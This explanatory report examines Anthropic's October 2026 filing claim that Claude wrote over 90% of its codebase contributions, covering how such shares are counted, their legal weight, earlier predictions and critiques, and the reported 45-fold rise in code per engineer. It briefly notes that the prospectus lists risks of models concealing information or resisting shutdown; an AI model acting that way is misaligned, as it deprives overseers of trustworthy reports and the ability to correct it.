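# Anthropic's October 2026 statement that Claude does over 90% of its coding

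## What Anthropic disclosed and the terms needed to read it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that develops and sells a family of models called Claude. On 26 October 2026 it published the document that US law requires before a company first offers shares to the public. In it, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. A codebase is all the program code that a company keeps and runs. Anthropic's includes the programs it uses to build new AI models, so the statement is relevant to how much AI already helps build its successors.

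*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 on 5 November, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the "contributed content" in Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. It also reports that in the third quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. According to the item, AI once only completed single lines of code, but Claude now takes part in experiments, training data processing, model evaluations and safety audits. A notice at the end states that AI generated the item from third-party data, so its exact wording is not reliable enough to support fine distinctions.

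The figure covers code added to the codebase in one month, and most of the code Anthropic runs may be older. Anthropic used the verb "write", which doesn't specify who decided what to write or who checked it.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), known as an S-1/A, on 2 November. The 90% figure dates from the first version, because LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) appeared on 27 October, before the amendment was filed. 金融界 cites the amendment for both the 90% share and a 45-fold rise. The share therefore appears in both versions, while the 45-fold rise is attributed only to the amendment.

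LeMagIT's headline, which translates as "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", refers to Claude's code rather than Anthropic's. A model such as Claude consists mainly of billions of numbers that a training process sets, rather than code that a person or an AI writes. Anthropic's claim is about the software around the model, which runs the training, delivers Claude's answers to customers, and does the many ordinary jobs that any software company needs.

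The filing included a September figure, although its accounts stopped in June. van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, noticed that the first version left third-quarter revenue blank but estimated what share of nine-month revenue came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic could not produce full third-quarter statements to the standard of an S-1 within 26 days. The amendment added results to 30 September, according to the CNBC report that Tsai (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic S-1*. A company can count September's code in early October by querying its own records, but closing the books takes weeks because other people have to be able to rely on them.

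### Claude as a coding agent

Former OpenAI researchers led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Customers can ask Claude questions in a chat window, build it into their own products, or give it longer tasks. The main product for programming is Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in February 2025 and opened to the general public that May. Anthropic's own staff also use Claude Code.

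Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and corrects its work over many steps. It uses the same kind of model that answers questions in a chat window, but software around the model lets it act on a computer and feeds the results back to it. If a command fails, the model reads the error message and tries again.

Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history by how much of the work people still did. From 2023 to 2025, staff asked chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into a text editor. Next came coding agents, which could write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. By June 2026, agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. A statement that AI "wrote" some code could describe any of these arrangements, including the first, in which a person handled every line.

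### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a program that scores test results crashes whenever a results file is empty. An engineer describes the bug to a coding agent in a sentence or two and asks for a fix. The agent searches the files, finds the failing function and changes a few lines. It writes a small test with an empty file and runs all the tests. One of the older tests now fails, so the agent revises its fix and runs them again.

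When the tests pass, the agent records its work as a commit, which is one saved set of changes to a codebase. The commit lists which lines the agent added or removed, with a date, a short explanation and the name of an author. At this stage the change exists only in a side copy of the code, so the program everyone else uses still crashes.

To add the repair to the shared codebase, the engineer or the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that may bundle several commits. During code review, automated tests run again, and a reviewer (a colleague or another AI model) reads the changed lines and may ask for a different approach. The agent can make the corrections. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request, which adds the change to the codebase. The company may release the new version to users minutes or weeks later.

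If a person finds a bug, asks an AI agent to fix it and accepts the fix, the whole fix still counts as AI-authored when the agent typed every line. "Contributions" could mean lines, commits or pull requests, and could include or exclude work that was never merged.

In June 2026, WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* reported that Anthropic's engineers chose the work, reviewed the generated changes and decided what to merge. In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by company researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), reported that human attention had become the bottleneck on what agents could produce.

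### The legal standing of the figure

An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks for potential buyers. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that files confidentially must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before its road show, the round of presentations to investors. The company then fills in missing details through amendments. The cover of the October version left the number of shares and the price blank and carried a notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

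The same cover states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff read such filings and send the company comments, which can include requests to support a particular claim, but they do not inspect the company's records and recount its code. They publish their comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect.

The threat of lawsuits gives the document its weight. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the registered shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that readers needed in order not to be misled. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them, or even that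 it was careless. Directors and underwriters (the banks that manage the sale) are also liable, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably.

Section 11 makes it a serious risk for Anthropic to invent the coding figure. Anthropic filed after September had ended, so the 90% is a claim about the past, and the usual warnings that forecasts are uncertain don't protect it. The law does much less to deter the company from choosing a flattering measure. A buyer who sued would have to show that the figure was false or misleading on a fair reading of "contributions", and that a more modest number would have mattered to investors. Damages are based on the fall in the share price, and the company can reduce them by proving that something else caused the fall. Anthropic probably has at least one internal count above 90%, but other reasonable counts may be lower, and Section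 11 gives the company little reason to publish them.

The figure also lacks the assurance that auditors give the accounts. An audit covers only the financial statements and their notes, and judges whether they fairly present the company's position under accounting rules. Accounts for part of a year usually get a lighter check, called a review. No accounting rule defines the share of code that an AI wrote, and the numbers behind such a share come from the software that stores the code, not from the financial records that auditors test. Auditors do read the rest of a prospectus for conflicts with the accounts, but an income statement contains nothing they could compare with a code share.

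In guidance published in 2020, the SEC asked companies that use operating figures of this kind in management's discussion of results to define each one clearly, explain how they calculate it and say why it is useful to investors. A reader can check the coding figure for the same three things, wherever it appears in the prospectus.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the 90% figure because it sells Claude as a coding tool. In February 2026 it put Claude Code's run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, at over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of that year. Customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra. They pay per token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. An agent that reads a codebase, edits it, runs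 tests and checks its own work calls the model many times, so a customer who gives it more work can pay Anthropic more without adding users. A software company that hears that Claude does over 90% of Anthropic's coding has a reason to try the same.

Other uses of Claude bring in less revenue per user than coding, at least in large organisations. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported from the S-1 that Claude Enterprise users who do not code average under $75 a month. Some investors already doubted that coding could drive much more growth. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, listed "Growth Slows as the Coding Era Ends" among five points that the market had missed or mispriced. Revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising about 144% the quarter before.

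Anthropic was selling new shares and some existing holders were selling theirs, so both had a stronger interest in a high share price. The coding figure also supports the plan that Anthropic presented to buyers. Mowshowitz took the core of that plan to be "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with people doing little of the work. On his reading of the S-1, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Claude writing nearly all the new code in September looks like progress toward that goal.

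Anthropic had published similar figures before October, but most of them also date from the run-up to the sale. Anthropic reported in the June paper that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and it sent the confidential draft to the SEC the same month. The employment study by Wilmers and colleagues came out ten days before the public filing.

The prospectus discloses unflattering risks, including that models may conceal information or resist being shut down. Securities law encourages companies to disclose risks, but it doesn't put comparable pressure on how they define a favourable number, so an outside check on that would have to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes placing independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company,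 with access to data and systems comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Among other tasks, they would monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. With that access, they could compare a published figure for Claude's share of coding with the records behind it.

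## How a company counts the share of its code that AI wrote

An outside evaluator who wanted to check Anthropic's 90% against the company's records would first have to know what to count. Any figure of this kind is a fraction:

AI share of code = code attributed to AI ÷ all code counted

To calculate the share of its code that AI wrote, a company has to choose a unit, a period, a body of code, and a rule for deciding which code came from AI. The September figure has a clear period but no clear unit. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), a Brazilian report on the amended filing, treats 90% of "contributions" as 90% of the code, which is right only if contributions are weighted by size.

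AI's share of a company's code can rise even if its engineers write as much by hand as before. Suppose they write 1,000 lines a month. AI's share is 80% if it writes 4,000 lines in the same month, and 90% if it writes 9,000. Going from 80% to 90% therefore takes more than twice as much AI output.

A company-wide share also depends heavily on the people who use AI most. If one engineer in a team of ten merges 9,100 lines from AI agents in a week and the other nine each write 100 lines by hand, AI wrote 91% of the team's code. Anthropic has some very heavy users. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying he shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude.

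### What goes into the count

Lines of code are a convenient unit because each commit lists the ones it adds and removes. But a line may hold a dense formula or a single bracket. An engineer who deletes 500 redundant lines adds nothing to a count of new lines. An agent that moves an old function into a new file can appear to have written it, because the move is recorded as lines removed from one file and added to another.

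Some companies count characters instead. In 2024, Google researchers described a measure for a tool that completes code as engineers type. They divided the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed, ignoring pasted text. By that measure, AI accounted for about half of the characters in June 2024. In October, however, Google put AI's share of its code at 25%, according to a TechSpot roundup. The tools are very unlikely to have got worse between June and October, so the two figures almost certainly measured different things.

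A count of commits or pull requests gives a one-word correction the same weight as a new feature of 5,000 lines. If engineers keep the small, delicate fixes and hand larger changes to AI, AI's share of pull requests will be lower than its share of lines, but its share of commits will be higher than its share of lines if agents split their work into many small commits.

A company also has to decide whether to count only merged code or everything that people and agents write. Agents write a lot of code that nobody merges, such as failed attempts, short experiments and scripts that draw one chart. Few people will write a throwaway script by hand when an agent can do it in a minute, so including this code raises AI's share. Tests usually stay in the codebase. Coding agents write many of them to check their own work, so leaving tests out would probably lower AI's share. Configuration files, which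 hold a program's settings, are often short, so a line count gives them little weight even when a wrong setting could stop the whole program.

Conventional, non-AI programs also produce code. A common example is a lock file, which lists the exact version of every outside component a program uses and can run to thousands of lines. A company can leave such files out of the count. If it counts them as code that AI did not write, AI's share falls. If it credits whoever ran the command that created the file, AI's share rises when an AI agent ran the command.

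Code that Claude and an engineer both worked on is harder to count. Suppose Claude drafts 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 30 of them before the merge. Claude's share is 70% if the company counts line by line, but 100% if it credits the whole commit to whoever drafted it. Under the usual rules, a line also counts as AI-written when an engineer dictates exactly what condition to test and what value to return, although the engineer has in effect already written the line in English.

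### Tracing lines to AI

The simplest method is to search the company's commit history for a label. By default, Claude Code adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as a co-author. The label covers the whole commit, so this method overcounts when a person wrote part of the change. It undercounts when an engineer switches the label off, or copies code from a chat window and commits it without mentioning Claude. Some teams also squash several commits into one when they merge, which can drop the label or extend it to work done without AI.

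Agent logs are more detailed, because the software around the model can record every edit the agent makes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used such records in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session from its transcript, and the researchers compared its labels with automatic records of whether the session had added or deleted any lines. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. The researchers could not tell whether anyone went on to use the code, which is a general weakness of logs. If an agent writes a function four times before its tests pass, a log may show four functions even though the codebase gains only one.

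Logs can also undercount AI-written code. An agent may change hundreds of files by running a command instead of using its editing tool, or an engineer may use an AI product that the company doesn't log. A company that counted only interactive sessions would also miss the work done in non-interactive use. The study covered only interactive sessions, and Anthropic described the non-interactive use it left out as a substantial share of activity.

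To find out which of the agent's lines survived, a company can store the agent's output and compare it with the lines that engineers merge. An exact comparison undercounts Claude's lines, because a line no longer matches if a formatting tool changes its spacing or an engineer renames a variable. A looser comparison that accepts similar lines catches those cases but also credits Claude with some lines that a person wrote. Short lines are the hardest to attribute, since thousands of functions end with the same bracket.

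Outsiders have none of these records. A study in the journal *Science*, which Nolan cites, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions from the text alone. This method works on any public code, but it makes mistakes when a person's style resembles a model's. Outsiders also cannot use it on a private codebase such as Anthropic's.

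### What Anthropic has published about its method

Anthropic explained its count in a footnote to the June paper. It attributed to Claude over 80% of the lines merged to production, the software in live use, as of May 2026. It added that its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. In covering the paper, WinBuzzer put 80% in its headline, while The Decoder used the broader figure in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

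Anthropic called its 80% figure conservative for two reasons. Its attribution system has gaps, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no person typed. If Claude wrote 82% of merged lines and conventional tools produced another 8%, people wrote only 10%. Claude's share of the code written by either Claude or people would be 82 ÷ 92, or 89%. Anthropic did not publish the size of either effect, so outsiders cannot correct the figure for them.

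Anthropic presents the gaps only as a source of undercounting. That is plausible if the system depends on labels or logs that sometimes go missing, but any of the usual methods can also credit Claude with lines a person wrote. The paper does not explain which method Anthropic uses, how much of a line an engineer must change to get credit for it, or how often the system makes mistakes. Anthropic could estimate the error rate by asking engineers to mark who wrote what in a few hundred of their recent commits.

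The June paper also describes the same figure in two ways, as code merged into Anthropic's codebase in the main text and as lines merged to production in the footnote. The two counts may differ, because much research code never goes into production. For example, a researcher may write a program to test a new training method, run it for a week and keep it for reference.

It is unclear which measure the September figure is based on. If it uses the stricter one, the share of merged code that Anthropic credits to Claude rose from over 80% to over 90% in four months. If it includes scripts and experiments, the share may not have risen, because Anthropic's leaders were already giving that number in the spring. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said "90%-plus" on a podcast that TechSpot reported on.

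The stricter measure seems more likely. According to TecStudio, the filing describes the June paper, and a script that an engineer deletes after one run never becomes a contribution to the codebase. But Anthropic has used such figures loosely before. In January 2026 Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. A 2025 dispute over whether Anthropic had reached 90% also concerned definitions.

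### One week of code under three definitions

A hypothetical team works with Claude for a week. Claude writes 6,000 lines that the team merges in 8 pull requests. The engineers write 2,000 lines by hand in another 12 pull requests. One of those 12 also contains a 2,000-line lock file generated by a conventional tool. Claude also writes 12,000 lines of scripts and trial code, which the engineers run and then delete.

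| What the team counts | Claude's part | Total | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Merged lines, including the lock file | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Lines that Claude or a person wrote, merged or not | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90% |

Smaller changes to the counting rules also change the results. Leaving out the lock file would raise Claude's share of merged lines from 60% to 75%. If Claude had suggested even one line in each of the engineers' 12 pull requests, the team could report that 100% of its pull requests were AI-assisted.

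The count of merged lines is closest to the method in Anthropic's June footnote, and the count that includes deleted scripts is closest to its leaders' estimate. The two real figures, over 80% and at least 90%, are much closer together than 60% and 90%, partly because Claude already wrote over 80% of merged lines, so adding scripts and experiments could raise the figure by less than 20 percentage points.

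### Figures from other companies

Google's 75%, from spring 2026, is the figure most comparable to Anthropic's. TechSpot reports earlier Google figures of 25% for October 2024 and 50% for late 2025. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the October 2024 figure, he described it as new code that AI generated and engineers reviewed and accepted. If Google still counts this way, its 75% and Anthropic's 80% both measure roughly the share of new code the company kept that AI wrote. Google may use a different unit, though, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a difference between the companies.

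It is fairer to compare Google's spring 2026 figure with Anthropic's figure for May than with its figure for September, because Google's share was rising quickly. It rose 25 percentage points between late 2025 and spring 2026. Even if it rose much more slowly after that, it could have been close to 90% by September.

Microsoft's figure is much older and seems to describe something different. In April 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that between 20% and 30% of the code in the company's repositories, and in some projects, was "written by software". Taken literally, this includes decades of old code, and it would be surprising if AI had written a quarter of that by early 2025. Nadella may have meant new code, or may have included the output of conventional tools. Under either reading, the figure is not usefully comparable with Anthropic's.

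Even less information is available for OpenAI and Meta. TechSpot's list of eleven companies includes neither. The 100% figure that Nolan reported from OpenAI came from one researcher, who posts under the name Roon and was describing personal work rather than the company's. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted in April 2025 that AI might do half of the company's development within a year, but "development" includes more than writing code.

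Navigara, which sells tools that measure engineering performance, published the press release *Big Tech Engineering Performance Rose 150% Per Developer Over 18 Months* in September 2026. The company scored 137,592 commits from the public repositories of six organisations, including Google and Microsoft. The result is about how much each developer shipped, not who or what wrote it, and public repositories exclude the private code that most of these companies' products run on.

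Smaller companies' figures vary just as much in what they cover. Snap reports that AI generates over 65% of its new code, a similar kind of claim to Google's. The financial technology company Chime says that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months. A change can count as AI-assisted even if a person wrote most of it, so Chime's staff may simply have started using a new tool in that time.

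### Why a share of code is not a share of effort or decisions

Even a perfectly measured share would cover only the text that the work produced. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to a single debugging flag. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimated that it would normally take two to three days. Turning off a flag may change only one line, so this work would add almost nothing to Claude's line count. An agent can add far more by writing 1,000 lines of routine tests in minutes.

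Much of the work people do with coding agents is not mainly about writing code. People used about 56% of the Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's study to write, fix or test code or to coordinate other agents. They used the rest to run and configure software, plan or explore, analyse data, or write documents.

AI's share of a company's code can be much larger than its share of the effort. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30% of the week typing code and the rest on design, meetings and tracking down faults. If Claude does more than 90% of the typing, it does work that used to fill more than 27% of the engineer's week. The engineer saves less time than that, because instructing Claude and checking the results also take time.

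The study also measured who made the decisions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. So Claude may write all the code in a session even though a person made most of the planning decisions.

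These percentages are rough, and they describe Claude Code users in general rather than Anthropic's own engineers. Counting decisions, like counting pull requests, also gives large and small items equal weight. Choosing which product to build counts as one decision, and so does choosing which file to edit. The 30% of planning decisions that Claude made could therefore include several of the important ones or almost none.

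## How Claude's share rose from early 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic has given three company-wide figures for Claude's share of code that are dated and at least partly defined. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that staff merged. In May 2026, it wrote over 80% of the lines merged to production. In September 2026, it wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to 金融界's report on the amended filing.

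The figures for February 2025 and May 2026 come from *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group. They used public test results and previously unpublished company data to argue that AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic used the same measure for both dates, so the rise between them is better established than the rise from May to September, when the measure may have changed.

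The starting value may still be too low, because labels and agent logs would have missed most of the code that staff copied from chat windows at the time. If so, part of the jump in 2025 came from better records rather than more AI-written code. This can't explain much of the total rise, because even if the true starting share was 15%, the increase would still be at least 65 percentage points.

Claude's share rose mostly because Claude added code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was about 1.6 times an engineer's daily output in 2024. Some of that 20% came from conventional tools, so people may have typed less than before, but Claude's share would have risen steeply even if they had typed just as much.

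### The March 2025 prediction

In March 2025, a few weeks after Claude Code's launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

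In October 2025, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published a reply, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which quotes the prediction and Amodei's later remarks about it. Amodei did not specify whose code the 90% referred to or how to count it. His wording suggests code in general, but Redwood Research read it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone.

### What staff reported in August 2025

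*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. The survey took place a month before Amodei's six months ran out. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work. They put the figure for a year earlier at 28%, but they gave that number from memory in the same survey. Keen users may also have been more likely to respond.

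The 59% is the share of work in which engineers used Claude, not the share of code Claude wrote. An engineer who asked Claude how a function worked and then fixed it by hand had used Claude for the task, although Claude wrote none of the fix. Debugging was the most common daily use, reported by 55% of respondents, while 42% used Claude daily to explain existing code and 37% to build new features.

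More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, and others that it needed a light check. In interviews, engineers said they went back and forth with Claude and checked its output, especially on complex or high-stakes tasks.

The interviews also help explain why different counts of Anthropic's code diverged so much in 2025. Interviewees tended to give Claude tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check. One interviewee sent throwaway debugging and research code straight to Claude, but kept design problems and anything conceptually difficult. If many colleagues worked this way, Claude's share of short-lived code was well above its share of merged code.

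Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Code from this work raises Claude's share without replacing code a person would have written.

Anthropic's usage records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, also show staff handing more work to Claude. Claude Code took about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. Over the same period, building new features grew from 14% to 37% of what staff used it for, and designing or planning code grew from 1% to 10%.

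### Redwood Research's reply

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the March prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams", then "not uniformly". Various news articles reported 90% as the company-wide figure.

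Redwood Research concluded that the company-wide claim was wrong. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged across Anthropic, and that only a minority of teams had reached about 90%. It thought AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as one-off scripts. It warned that this broader share was hard to measure and could depend heavily on what the count included.

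The estimates for teams and for the company are consistent. If the teams at 90% produced a quarter of the merged code, for example, the rest of the company had to average only about 37% for the total to be 50%.

According to the reply, a fair test of the prediction should also count only the kinds of code that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, probably measured by commits to the relevant repositories. It should exclude code that models produce as practice during training, programs better described as training data, and probably one-off scripts. Code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI should still count if it is the sort of code that people write.

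Redwood Research drew on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, and did not publish a calculation. But Anthropic's later figures make the 50% estimate plausible. A straight line from 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026 passes through about 44% in October 2025. The reply also distinguishes merged code from all useful code, much as Anthropic's June paper does.

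Much of the reply criticised Amodei for qualifying the claim only when Benioff asked and never clearly correcting it, and said he had an incentive to make the prediction look right and AI progress look fast. The reply also defended him, saying that people often misreport his March forecast as a prediction that AI would write essentially all code within a year, when he had said only that it might.

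In its reply, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the share in a more formal document, such as a new model's system card, and to explain how it measured it. The June 2026 paper only partly met this request, because it left out the attribution method. Redwood Research also cautioned against reading too much into the number, guessing that even if the true share were 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

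### How the prediction fared

The prediction was far too high as a forecast for all software. Google, which develops its own coding models, put AI's share of its code at only 50% in late 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub in June 2026. That figure leaves out other AI tools and unlabeled AI-written commits, but these would have to add a great deal to bring the total to 90%.

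Amodei's prediction was also wrong about the lines merged across Anthropic. The company reported only "more than 80%" for May 2026, fourteen months after he spoke. If the September figure uses the same measure, Claude's share passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction, while Redwood Research had expected 9 to 15 months. Leaving auto-generated files out of the count could put the date in the spring of 2026.

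Amodei's prediction comes closest to being right if the count includes every useful script and experiment. By that count, Claude may have written 90% or nearly 90% of Anthropic's code by October 2025, but nobody has published a measurement from the time. Some individual teams seem to have reached 90% by then. That is a much weaker result than Amodei predicted, because it covers only the heaviest users at a company that makes the tool.

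The twelve-month forecast is harder to judge because Amodei said only that it might come true. By March 2026 AI was writing all of some engineers' code, but not yet essentially all of Anthropic's merged code, since the share for May was still only "more than 80%".

### Why the highest figures came first

The figures announced in 2026 covered different people and different bodies of code, so their apparent decline doesn't show that Claude's share fell. In January Boris Cherny put the share at "pretty much 100%" for the company. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* appeared some time before the June paper, which gave over 80% as its main figure.

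| What the figure covers | Date | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cherny's own code | December 2025 and January 2026 | 100% |
| The code of Claude Code itself | January 2026 | about 90% |
| The whole company, measure unstated | January 2026 | 70–90% |
| The whole company, lines merged to production | May 2026 | over 80% |
| The whole company, including scripts and experiments | by June 2026 | 90% or more |

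As head of Claude Code, Cherny was probably an unusually heavy user of it, and he no longer made even small edits by hand. When he extended the 100% figure to the rest of the company, he was probably generalising from colleagues who worked similarly. The range a spokesperson gave Nolan had to include engineers who still wrote much of their own code.

Readers can also mistake a figure for one product for a company-wide figure. Tech Newsday reported that AI wrote roughly 90% of Claude Code's codebase, but its headline was about "the code behind Claude". AI's share of Anthropic's other software could be higher or lower.

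### Model releases and the rise

Claude's share grew as Anthropic released better models and tools. Anthropic marked its main releases on a chart of the code merged per engineer. That amount stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer. The chart doesn't show Claude's share, which rose over the same period.

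In late January 2026, Cherny said that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written all his code for more than two months. That dates the change to around November 2025, when Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model.

Claude's share may have risen partly because newer models can complete longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites METR estimates of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. An engineer using a model that can only complete four-minute tasks has to write most of a new feature or assemble it from snippets, while a model that can handle 12-hour tasks may be able to write the whole feature.

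The rise from May to September 2026 is harder to match to releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, according to AllMind, so they had little time to affect that month's figure. Mowshowitz wrote that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and gave this as one reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. But public release dates don't reliably show which models Anthropic's staff were using, because staff can use some models before customers do. The company's chart marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release.

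Claude's share rose as Anthropic released new models, but this is only a correlation. Anthropic released so many models in these 19 months that almost any increase would have followed one of them. Over the same period, engineers were learning how to instruct agents and taking on projects they would otherwise have left undone. Redwood Research suggested that staff may have used AI as much as they could to test their own product, which would increase Claude's share even if the model stayed the same.

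Anthropic could better separate these causes by publishing weekly shares, because gradual learning could not easily explain a jump within days of each new model's arrival. It could also give a new model to some teams a few weeks before others and compare their shares.

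## The reported 45-fold rise in code per engineer

金融界, citing the amended filing, reported that in the third quarter of 2026 each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code to the codebase per day as the daily average for all of 2024. The amount of code per engineer can keep growing even once Claude's share of the code passes 90% and has little room left to rise.

TecStudio's headline described this as a 45-fold rise in productivity, which is a much bigger claim. If the average engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, for example, a 45-fold increase would be 4,500 lines a day, but the multiple doesn't show what those lines do or whether anybody needed them.

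### Seven quarters of growth

Anthropic's June paper charts code per person for each quarter up to the second quarter of 2026. The multiples for 2025 are approximate.

| Quarter | Code per engineer, as a multiple of the 2024 level | Growth on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.9 | 27% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 32% |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 132% |
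| Q2 2026 | 8 | 38% |
| Q3 2026 | over 45 | over 460% |

The last figure is far above the trend. From the fourth quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, code per engineer grew by an average of about 79% a quarter. Another quarter at that pace would have raised it to about 14 times the 2024 level. Even growth at the rate of the first quarter of 2026, the fastest until then, would have raised it to only about 19 times that level.

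The starting figure of 8 may be slightly low, because Anthropic published it before the second quarter ended. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, fitted an exponential curve to the earlier figures and got more than 10 for the end of June. Starting from 10 would still leave a 4.5-fold rise to explain.

### Unit, baseline and average

The June figure counts lines of code merged per engineer per day. 金融界 mentions only the amount of code contributed, not lines or merging. If the filing also counts scripts and experiments that engineers never put into production, its total could be several times as large. The multiple would rise less than the total if Anthropic counted 2024 code the same way, since engineers wrote throwaway code then too. If Anthropic used the broader count only for 2026, the multiple would rise as much as the total, but that would be a serious error in a document that investors can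 sue over.

The baseline appears to be the same, since the main text of the June paper compares the second quarter with 2024, as the filing does. The paper's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, while Kwa gives it as 2021–2024. Adding the three earlier years changes almost nothing because output was flat until the end of 2024. Adding 2025 would raise the baseline by about 16% if every year had equal weight, and somewhat more if years with more engineers counted for more. Neither change is nearly large enough to explain a fivefold jump.

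The type of average matters more. Anthropic wrote that the "typical engineer" merged eight times as much code, which suggests a median, the engineer in the middle of the ranking. According to Kwa, the figure is a mean, the total code divided by the number of contributors, and a few people can raise a mean substantially. Suppose 100 engineers each merged 100 lines a day in 2024. If 95 of them now merge 800 lines a day and the other five run large automated jobs that merge 74,800 lines a day each, the mean is 45 times the 2024 level, but the typical engineer merges only eight times as much as before.

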